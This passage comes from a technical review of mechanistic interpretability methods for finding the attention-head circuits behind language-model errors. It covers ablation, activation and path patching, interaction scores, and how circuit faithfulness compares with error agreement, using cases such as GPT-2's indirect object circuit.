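Models hallucinated more after both groups were removed than after only the driving heads were removed, so at least some of the resisting heads' effect probably reaches the answer without going through the driving heads. If the resisting heads worked only by weakening driving heads in other layers, removing them as well should have made no further difference. The inference is a bit shaky, because many weaker driving heads stayed in place and the joint condition may have removed fewer driving heads than the other one. The results fit competition between the two groups at least as well as they fit a chain in which one acts through the other.

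### Heads that copy a false number from the prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment on counting. The researchers asked three models to describe, for example, "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. They used only images that the model counted correctly when asked directly, so it could give the right answer even for the images it got wrong. With two to four objects, the models usually corrected the prompt, but with more than four they repeated the false number up to 80–90% of the time.

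The researchers ablated one head at a time, ranked the heads by how often this changed the false number to the true one, and then ablated the top few together. Their version of mean ablation replaces a head's output at every token with its average over the tokens of the same prompt. This removes differences between tokens but may leave some information about the false number. The control heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones.

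| Model | Heads removed | Repeats the false number: intact | Random heads removed | Chosen heads removed | Gives the true count: intact | Chosen heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

These effects are large, and the models gave the true count more often as they gave false ones less often, so they were not just becoming incoherent. Accuracy on the direct counting question hardly changed in two models and rose by 4 points in LLaVA-OneVision. Removing the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a false colour named in the prompt, as in "Describe the purple banana". The acceptance rate fell from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL, and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro.

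Many of the heads are in the first layer, including seven of the ten in LLaVA-OneVision. They are natural candidates for senders, because anything they pick up at the false number's position can reach the answer only through a later head. But those seven share a layer, so they must at least start out working in parallel.

The group in Qwen2-VL has only three heads, two in the first layer and one in layer 11, so it is small enough to check whether they act as a chain. Removing the stronger first-layer head on its own corrected 38.9% of the errors, and removing the layer-11 head corrected 16.7%. If the first-layer head acted only through the layer-11 head, removing either one should correct about the same share of errors. Most of the first-layer head's effect therefore probably takes other routes, unless the layer-11 head also does something useful, whose loss would offset the benefit of removing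 it. Heads at the same two positions show a similar difference in LLaVA-OneVision (49.0% and 27.9%), which is built on the same language model.

There is some evidence that the early heads affect later ones. After the early heads were removed, the models' attention to the image increased while they wrote their answers, by as much as 12 percentage points in an early layer of LLaVA-OneVision. This might be how the removal corrects the count. But the models were by then writing different text, which could itself have changed their attention. The paper did not trace these secondary changes. The obvious next experiment would be to remove the early heads while holding the later heads' attention at its original values.

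### Heads that respond to irrelevant content

If someone puts soup on a table and turns on the stove, the soup gets colder. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that both people and language models often get such questions wrong, and that irrelevant details greatly affect how often they do. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

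To find the heads behind this sensitivity in models, Studdiford and Lupyan made small changes to each prompt. Some changed an irrelevant detail, such as "painting" to "mountain", and others changed something that determines the answer, such as "North of" to "South of". They then inserted each head's output from the changed prompt into a run on the original. They classed a head as content-sensitive if irrelevant changes moved the margin between the two answers more than relevant ones did, and as abstraction-sensitive if relevant changes moved it more.

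In Gemma 4 12B, the outputs of the ten most content-sensitive heads predicted which held-out questions people would find difficult, with significant results in 8 of 11 categories. This is a correlation, so Studdiford and Lupyan also zeroed increasing numbers of heads, up to half of those in the model, and used five random sets of heads as controls for each number. Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the similarity between the model's answers and people's more than removing random heads did, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less.

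But a model can become less human-like without becoming more accurate. Across 15 models, removing the content-sensitive heads lowered the right answer's lead by more than removing random heads did. Only Gemma 4 12B had a larger lead after losing content-sensitive heads than after losing random ones. That result compares two versions of the model with heads removed, so it doesn't show that either did better than the intact model. These heads help explain where human-like errors occur, but removing them isn't a way to prevent errors.

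The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones. Studdiford and Lupyan scored every head separately and did not test whether the early heads pass surface details to later heads that compute the relation.

### From an effect of removal to a pipeline

To get from results like these to a cross-layer circuit behind the error, one needs an argument roughly like this:

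1. Removing the heads makes the error rarer.
2. The heads affect the answer through one another, not side by side.
3. The later heads get the misleading information from the earlier heads in the group.
4. What they pass along matters for the error in particular, not for the task in general.
5. Therefore, the heads form a pipeline that produces the error.

There is good evidence that removing certain heads makes errors involving false labels and false premises rarer. The evidence is a bit weaker for any single head than for a group, and a head's effect on its own can differ from its effect in a group. In Qwen2-VL, removing the best three heads together corrected 67.1% of the errors, but removing the best ten corrected only 3.4%, although removing each of the extra seven on its own had corrected some errors. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* suggests that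 the larger removal interfered with the model's ability to generate text at all.

Removing the heads does not show that they work in sequence, since heads that contribute in parallel can give the same results. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) describe a clear case of heads working in parallel. They gave Gemma-2 9B examples like "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The model learned to answer 7, which is wrong as arithmetic but follows the rule in the examples.

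Ye and colleagues found six late heads that carry the "add one" rule to the answer. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt with ordinary sums, the model went from giving off-by-one answers 86% of the time to giving the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made almost no difference. This is about as strong as an ablation result can be, but it would look much the same whether or not the six heads formed a chain.

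Closer examination suggested that these heads and three weaker ones mostly perform different parts of the task. For an input digit $x$, one head raises the score of $x+1$, another lowers that of $x-1$, a third lowers that of $x$, and a fourth raises the scores of all digits greater than $x$. Adding the outputs of all nine heads to an unrelated prompt produced the complete rule.

Li and colleagues conclude from removing single heads in their long puzzles that the heads behind wrong answers suppress a correct mechanism by interacting with it. This wording implies that the heads act in sequence, but removing a head would also restore the right answer if the two groups never interacted and the answer depended only on which group's total contribution was larger.

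The source of the misleading information is the least studied part. A removal experiment changes what a head writes but usually doesn't test what it reads. Even when a late head has been shown to copy a false label, its input could come from an earlier head in the group, a head nobody has examined, or an MLP. Ye and colleagues, however, traced the late heads' inputs. For the strongest late head, they changed only what earlier heads contributed to its values, and found three heads that attend from each example's answer to the "=" before it. This is evidence of a connection between layers, which removing the late heads could not have provided.

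The false-label heads may not meet the last requirement, specificity. Their prefix-matching score is higher when they attend to the labels of similar examples, whether or not those labels are true. Given correct examples, the same heads would presumably promote the correct label, so "false" describes the prompts more than the heads. When Halawi and colleagues removed the heads, accuracy with correct examples fell only slightly, perhaps because the model can often classify the item without copying, but it fell by 6 points on Ethos.

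Jiang and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to use their finding to correct errors. To limit the damage to ordinary questions, they zeroed the driving heads only when a probe detected a conflict between text and image. Accuracy on neutral questions still fell from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3 and from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA-7B, though it stayed within 2 points of the original in the other three models. They say the probe may have made mistakes or the driving heads may also have useful functions in those two models.

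Some heads seem more specific to errors. After setting some heads aside, Li and colleagues found that the remaining early heads behind wrong predictions were almost entirely different from those behind right ones, and that removing the heads behind wrong predictions left correct predictions mostly intact. In vision-language models, removing the prompt-copying heads also had little effect on useful copying. When the models were instructed to repeat a sentence that matched the image, removing these heads left performance at 100% in LLaVA-OneVision and 99% in Janus-Pro, and lowered it from 100% to 96% in Qwen2-VL.

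The best way to check whether removing heads makes errors rarer is to remove the same heads on examples the model got right and on examples it got wrong. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 1,000 examples of each kind, zeroing up to 800 heads that a classifier had associated with right or wrong predictions, and an equal number of random heads. For the wrong predictions, it also records whether the new token is correct, since replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't fix the error.

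## Testing the connection between two heads

Removing a head takes its output away from every later component at once, so the result can't show which of them used it. To test a connection between two heads, researchers have to change only what the first head supplies to the second. The main method for this is path patching, a narrower form of activation patching.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of every head and MLP, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's output with its saved output. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each component shows where the model handles the difference between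 the prompts.

The map covers only that difference. Both prompts are in English, so a component that tracks the language has much the same output on both, and swapping it has almost no effect. Comparing the English prompt with "Il Colosseo è dentro" would identify that component but miss the ones that process the landmark. To study an error, one might compare a question followed by "I think it's Lyon" with the same question followed by "I think it's Paris". This keeps the token positions aligned, but it wouldn't find heads that respond to a suggestion regardless of which city it names.

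### Breaking a correct run and restoring one

Patching can go in two directions. *Breaking* (or noising) inserts a head's output from a run in which the model fails into a run in which it answers correctly, to see whether the right answer loses its lead. *Restoring* (or denoising) inserts a head's output from the correct run into the failed run, to see whether the right answer regains its lead.

The two directions can identify different heads. Suppose the right answer has a lead of 1 when heads $A$ and $B$ supply what it needs, and a lead of 0 otherwise.

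| What the right answer needs | Break A alone | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | Lead falls by 1 | No change |
| Either head | No change | Lead rises by 1 |

If a correct answer depends on both heads, we can detect both by breaking the answer one head at a time, but neither by restoring it one head at a time. If either head is enough, we can detect both by restoring the answer but neither by breaking it. For heads that contribute to an *error*, the two methods swap roles, because switching off such a head restores the correct answer.

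Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the gap between the two measurements. Let $d(r, h)$ be the right answer's lead when the head has its output from run $h$ and the rest of the model starts from run $r$, where 1 is the correct run and 0 the failed one. Then

$$\underbrace{d(1,1) - d(1,0)}_{\text{breaking}} - \underbrace{\left[d(0,1) - d(0,0)\right]}_{\text{restoring}} = \text{interaction}$$

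The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It is 1 in the first row of the table and −1 in the second. It tends to be small when the prompts are very similar. In a test of singular and plural verbs, where the prompts differed by one word, breaking and restoring heads gave almost identical rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small (rank correlation 0.996).

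Restoring a late head's output from the correct run can repair the answer even though the earlier heads that feed it are still in their failed state, because that output already includes the earlier heads' contribution. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone doesn't, so a researcher who only restored components would find the neuron and miss the head.

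### Path patching step by step

Both directions let everything after the patched head respond, so they measure a total effect. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to isolate the part that goes from a sender to a chosen receiver. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and save the output of every head in both runs.
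2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the changed prompt and holding every other head at its original output. The MLPs and normalisation steps recompute as usual.
3. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would now have, although its output is still held fixed.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only that query, key or value with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver responds normally.
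5. Compare the logit margin with that of the original run.

In the last run, the sender is back to normal, so any change in the margin must come through the receiver. Because the other heads were frozen in the second step, the sender's change could reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. "Direct" in this literature therefore usually means "not through another head". Testing the receiver's query, key and value separately also shows which type of composition links the two heads.

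### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used this procedure to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One way to solve this task, called indirect object identification, is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

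The table shows the main chain from early layers to late ones. In "9.6", for example, 9 is the layer and 6 is the head, both counted from zero.

| Heads | Where they write | Where they mainly attend | What they affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
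| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | final "to" | "Mary" | the logit of "Mary" |

When the model reaches the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads record that this name has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy that information to the final "to". The information then enters the queries of the name movers and shifts their attention away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

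The researchers worked backward from the answer. Their changed prompts kept the sentence but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They first patched the path from each head to the final logits, which identified the name movers. Next, they patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. This identified four heads, and patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers then traced paths into the values of those four heads back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and paths into the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token heads.

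This is much better evidence of a chain than removing each group of heads would be, because each step changes one connection and measures the effect on the answer. A head's effect can also differ between routes. Two duplicate-token heads supported the answer "Mary" through the S-inhibition heads' values, but seem to have worked against it through those heads' keys. A test that changed keys and values together would have shown only the net effect.

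Wang and colleagues also investigated what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name, its position or both were different. The lead of "Mary" was approximately

$$d \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads carry the right position for the repeated name and −1 if they carry the other name's position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position therefore matters more than the name. With both reversed, the measured lead was −3.16, so the name movers copied "John", an error produced by the same heads that normally prevent it.

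The position information seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with ones that carried the wrong position lowered the lead by at least 88% as much as changing the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% as much effect.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their analysis. They did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to serve as information about position, and they did not study the MLPs, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. They also skipped the name movers' keys because they thought "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much relevant information. Later work suggests this was a mistake for some sentences.

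The circuit also shows that the choice between breaking and restoring matters in a real model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that breaking gives low scores to the backup name movers, which take over when the ordinary name movers fail. Restoring gives scores near zero to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, whose output is useful only if other heads are also working. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.919 when the changed prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on this task was as low as 0.15.

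Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, reran the restoring experiment and found that head 9.9 alone had a recovery score of 1.02, where 1 would close the whole gap between the failed and correct runs. Head 9.9 comes near the end of the chain, and its output from the correct run already reflects what the S-inhibition heads supplied, so the score doesn't show that this head does the entire task.

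### How much of the effect a connection carries

Finding a connection doesn't show that it is the main one. Path patching can also test whether it is, if researchers state which routes they think matter and disrupt all the others. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to the standard account of induction heads, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

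By that account, an induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head, while its queries and values depend only on the current and attended tokens themselves. The researchers left these routes intact and filled every other route into the two induction heads with information from a random text. They then measured the average absolute change in the loss per token and converted it to a score:

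$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change with only the named routes intact}}{\text{change with no route into the heads intact}}$$

The standard account scored 28.2%. Much of the shortfall came from omitting first-layer heads that attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the token there, which the induction heads had apparently learned to use. Including these copies raised the score to 48.6%. The score for the claim about keys improved least, from about 53% to 56%, so the keys evidently depend on more than the preceding token. The induction heads do use the previous-token head's output, but in this model the two-head account leaves out at least half of what they do. These scores are for ordinary web text, and the standard account would presumably score higher on artificial repeated sequences.

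A similar problem arises when one sender has several receivers. Path patching changes one connection while the sender's other connections keep working, so it can't show how much several receivers carry together. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) deals with this by removing the sender and holding a whole group of receivers at their original outputs. The test would be the same in a language model, though the paper doesn't study one.

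Path patching had confirmed four later heads as receivers, but these connections accounted for almost none of the sender's effect. On the fifth of the data most affected by dust, holding the four heads fixed removed only about 3% of the effect (95% interval −0.6% to 6.4%), when it should have removed all of it if they carried the whole effect. Holding four control heads from the same layers fixed gave a figure of similar size, −4.1%. The rest of the effect may have gone through MLPs, through many other heads with small contributions, or straight to the output.

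### Total-effect scores for pairs of heads

The deductive-reasoning study by Nguyen and colleagues uses a looser version of path patching. They run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the changed prompt, and let everything between the sender and the receiver respond. They then take the receiver's altered output and insert it into a fresh run of the original prompt. If $d$ is the right answer's lead, the score for sender $A$ and receiver $B$ is the average over prompts of

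$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{changed}}}$$

A score of 0.2 means that the altered receiver takes away a fifth of the difference between the two prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, don't freeze the other heads, so their score can include indirect effects. In Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect object circuit, previous-token head 4.11 affects name mover 9.9 only through the induction and S-inhibition heads. Direct path patching from 4.11 to 9.9 should therefore show little effect, while a total-effect score could attribute the entire indirect effect to the pair. The score supports the claim that the later head mediates the earlier head's influence on the answer, but not that it reads the earlier head's output directly.

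In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the strongest links ran from head 2 in layer 10, which reads the conditions of rules in the prompt, to head 23 in layer 14, which helps match those conditions to known facts. Nguyen and colleagues note that the score is biased towards receivers with a large influence on the answer. If a receiver has little effect on the answer, no link to it can score high, even if the sender controls it completely.

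For studying errors, the looser score is arguably the better place to start. The influence of a misleading remark might pass through several heads before it affects the answer, and a search limited to direct links would have to find every step. Direct path patching can then identify the intermediate heads.

### Interaction scores

Another approach is to remove two components separately and together, and check whether the effects add up. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the effects of removing each one and $\Delta_{AB}$ is the effect of removing both, the normalised interaction score is

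$$I = \frac{\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B}{|\Delta_A| + |\Delta_B|}$$

A score of 0 means the effects add. If both effects are positive, a negative score means the two removals partly do the same damage. A positive score suggests that each component can compensate for the loss of the other.

This test is simpler than path patching but gives less information. In the toy example with five structures, the chain's two single effects and its joint effect are all 1, so its score is $(1 - 1 - 1)/2 = -0.5$. The structure in which the error requires both heads has the same effects and score, even though neither head influences the other. If either head alone is enough to produce the error, both single effects are 0 and the formula divides by zero, so in practice weak single effects can make the score very large. An interaction is a reason to look for a connection, but it can also arise because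 two independent contributions combine in a later layer.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured the absolute value of this score in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was again indirect object identification, with five pairs of names. For each pair, Khemais used a search to choose six important components from the model's 336 heads and 28 MLPs. Three of the five sets contained both a head and an MLP, and in each of these Khemais removed the first head and the first MLP.

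| Names | Earlier component | Later component | Size of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | MLP | head | 0.124 |
| Alice, Bob | MLP | head | 0.327 |
| Sarah, Tom | head | MLP | 0.066 |

The scores alone don't show whether the head acts through the MLP. The score is largest for Alice and Bob, but there the MLP is in an earlier layer than the head. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the head can't have affected the MLP. The MLP might have affected the head, or the two might have interacted later in the model. The head comes before the MLP only for Sarah and Tom, where the score is smallest. Checking the layer order therefore rules out the head acting through the MLP in two of the three cases, without further experiments. None of these pairs consists of two heads, so they are not evidence for a pipeline between heads.

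The signed value for Sarah and Tom was −0.117 logits, so removing both did slightly less damage than expected from their separate effects. A chain would produce that sign, but so would two independent components that are both needed. Khemais looked for a general rule for predicting the sign from the single effects and didn't find one.

Interactions can be much larger among groups of heads than between two. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 heads in the indirect object circuit with outputs from a prompt with other names, which lowered the correct name's lead by about 4.7 logits. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit must therefore have been reducing the correct name's lead when the circuit's outputs were replaced, and measuring each head's effect separately would not show this.

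### Tracing the signals behind a head's attention

Patching shows that a connection matters but not what passes along it. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace the signals that make a head attend where it does. Their method, ACC++, needs one ordinary run of the model and no second prompt.

It starts from the attention score before softmax. If $x_d$ is the vector at the position that attends and $x_s$ the vector at the position it attends to, the score is, apart from scaling,

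$$x_d^{\top}\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^{\top} u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^{\top} x_s)$$

where $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The right-hand side is its singular value decomposition, which splits the score into pairs of directions. Each pair has a query direction $u_k$ and a key direction $v_k$, with a strength $\sigma_k$. A pair contributes a lot when both vectors have a large component along their respective directions.

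Since $x_d$ and $x_s$ are sums of the outputs of earlier components, ACC++ can split each term further into one part per component. A candidate signal is what one component writes in one direction. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then removes candidates, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed candidates as the connections. ACC++ repeats this for each head it reaches, working back from the answer.

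For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this gave an average of 154 connections per prompt, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single direction. This gives some support to the idea that heads communicate through narrow channels, although the method looks for signals one direction at a time and stops once it has removed enough.

Name mover 9.9 received quite different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name mentioned. Four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 then attended from "to" to "Kelly". When the right name came first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house,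 Daniel gave a snack to", the signals had more general labels about sentence structure.

The signals written at "Kelly" enter the name mover's keys, the route that Wang and colleagues had set aside. They argued that the right name comes too early to carry useful information, which is more plausible when that name comes first. They also averaged over both name orders, which can hide a connection that exists in only one. This matters in practice for errors because the prompts that produce wrong answers are often few and varied, and an average might not show the circuit behind one of them.

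The labels may be unreliable, because one language model wrote them, another evaluated them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test for having a meaningful description. The threshold for removing candidates is a rule of thumb.

A bigger limitation is that the method explains a head's attention but not its effect on the answer. It covers only the query and key routes, so it would miss a sender that changes only the values a receiver copies, as the duplicate-token heads do. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals and found that this often affected task performance. Showing that a traced connection contributes to an error would require removing its signal on prompts the model gets wrong and measuring how the logit margin changes.

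## Do circuits that explain correct answers also explain wrong ones?

The indirect object circuit explains how GPT-2 small usually picks the right name, but the model occasionally picks the repeated name instead. For example, after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", it gives "Courtney" a higher probability than "Sara". If the circuit captures how the model processes such sentences, it should make the same mistake when run alone. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tests this for several tasks and circuits, then traces some of GPT-2's errors back through attention heads in different layers.

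### Faithfulness and error agreement

To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the result behaves like the full model. One common score uses the right answer's average lead over its strongest rival:

$$F = \frac{\bar d_{C} - \bar d_{\emptyset}}{\bar d_{M} - \bar d_{\emptyset}}$$

Here $\bar d_C$ is the average lead when only the circuit is intact, $\bar d_M$ is the average lead in the full model, and $\bar d_\emptyset$ is the average lead with an empty circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit's average lead equals the model's.

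An average like this can hide errors almost completely. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 prompts right by a wide lead and 5 wrong by a narrow one, and the empty circuit's average lead is 0.

| Prompts | Right answer's lead in the model | Right answer's lead in the circuit | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.0 | 3.8 | yes |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | yes |
| Average | 3.775 | 3.625 | 96 of 100 |

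The circuit has a faithfulness of 3.625/3.775, or 0.96, but reproduces only one of the five errors. The circuit and the model also give the same answer 96% of the time, so their agreement rate doesn't reveal the problem either.

The solution is to count separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. If $y$ is the right answer, $\hat y_M$ the model's answer and $\hat y_C$ the circuit's, then

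$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y) \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y)$$

In the example, the correct agreement $A_{\text{ok}}$ is 100% and the error agreement $A_{\text{err}}$ is 20%. On a task with many possible answers, the circuit agrees with the model's error only if it gives the *same* wrong answer.

### Circuits that are right where the model is wrong

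The study's main test gives GPT-2 small sentences about two people and has it choose between their names. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. In a second task, a four-layer model without MLPs names the next argument in a Python function's documentation. It chooses from 14 candidates and gets 35% of the prompts wrong. Six further tests give science questions or subtraction problems to models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

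For the first two tasks, the researchers tested circuits that other people had found by hand. They also used three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and discards those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns a gate for each one. The researchers set all three to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts it got wrong, so the objective did not reward the methods for finding right answers.

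The table shows the results for GPT-2. All columns except the last use mean ablation.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Error agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
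| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

With only two candidates, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must give the right answer. The hand-found circuit therefore corrects about 85% of the model's mistakes. It makes a few new ones, but still gets about 99.4% of prompts right, compared with 99.1% for the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly describes a circuit of 189 heads that does better alone than the intact model. Such circuits may explain well how to do the task, but they leave out whatever makes the model fail at it. The faithfulness scores above 1 are consistent with this, since the right name has a larger average lead in those circuits than in the full model.

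EAP-IG reproduces the most errors, probably in part because its circuit has at least 16 times as many connections as the other two automated circuits. A circuit that contained the whole model would reproduce every error without explaining any of them. Resample ablation raised error agreement for all four circuits but lowered correct agreement to between 91.2% and 97.8%. Optimal ablation left error agreement between 8.1% and 44.0%.

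The documentation task is the clearest exception. With mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, and with resample ablation it reproduced 66.3% of each. So a circuit can reproduce both about equally well, though this one reproduces neither very well. With optimal ablation, the gap reappeared, and the circuit reproduced 89.9% of correct answers but 60.0% of errors. A small gap can also be misleading. Switching from mean to resample ablation narrowed the gap for this task's hand-found circuit from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

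### Close calls and reweighted errors

When a model gets a prompt wrong, its top two answers often have similar scores, so a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. Low agreement between them on errors might just mean that answers with small margins are hard to reproduce. To check, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer whose margin over the runner-up was within 0.1 logits of the error's.

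On some of the science questions, this explained the gap. One circuit for Llama 3.1 reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, slightly below the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. For Gemma 2, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained on easier questions at three circuit sizes. The subtraction test is uninformative because only 20 of its 56 errors had a match.

On the name task, the hand-found circuit explains the model's correct answers but not most of its errors. With mean ablation on close calls, the circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. It gave the right name on the other 85% of the errors, so it evidently lacks most of what separates the two groups in the full model.

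A shortage of errors in the data used to find circuits may not explain why automated methods miss them. GPT-2 got only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for the search wrong, but Gemma 2 got 38.4% of its harder science questions wrong during the search. Even so, a circuit with 1% of Gemma 2's connections reproduced only 54.4% of errors, compared with 80.3% of correct answers.

In a follow-up with ACDC on the name task, the researchers gave errors more weight, making them count for half of the quantity that the search minimises. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At GPT-2's usual error rate, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers in 100,000 prompts. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

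Taking the replacement values from prompts that the model got wrong also raised error agreement, but adding a constant to the repeated name's logit raised it at least as much. Error agreement can therefore rise because a circuit is biased towards the wrong answer in general, even if nothing in the circuit explains particular mistakes. Any claim to have recovered the cause of an error needs a control for this bias.

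### How GPT-2 comes to choose the wrong name

For a case study, the researchers looked for heads outside the circuit found by hand that would bring the errors back. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one type of position, such as the last token or the first occurrence of the repeated name. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised both the number of additions and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. It selected 63 additions.

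The researchers then tested the extended circuit, without further changes, on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, which was more than the limit used in the search.

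Adding random sets of heads with a matching structure gave error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. So restoring almost any omitted heads helps somewhat, but no random set came close to the chosen one. To control for a general bias towards the wrong name, the researchers added a constant to the repeated name's logit in the original circuit, setting the constant so that correct agreement matched that of the extended circuit. This reproduced only 20.4% of errors.

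The 137 newly reproduced errors help trace causes because the original circuit gives the right name on these prompts, while the extended circuit gives the model's wrong name. Normally, the S-inhibition heads use information about the repeated name to steer the name movers away from it. The extended circuit also contains heads that carry information from the object of the sentence, such as "bone". This seems to change how the S-inhibition heads process the repeated name. Their signal to the name movers' queries changes, and the name movers attend more to the repeated name and copy it.

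Three experiments support this chain. In the first, the researchers used path patching to insert the changed S-inhibition signal into only the name movers' queries in the original circuit. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The changed signal is therefore enough to produce most of these errors. But it reflects all 63 additions, so this experiment can't show that the object is responsible.

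The second experiment tested the effect of the object word. The researchers replaced this word with "snack" in a copy of each sentence and recorded what the added heads retrieved from that position. They then inserted this content into the extended circuit while it processed the original sentence, keeping the heads' attention weights unchanged. The circuit now gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

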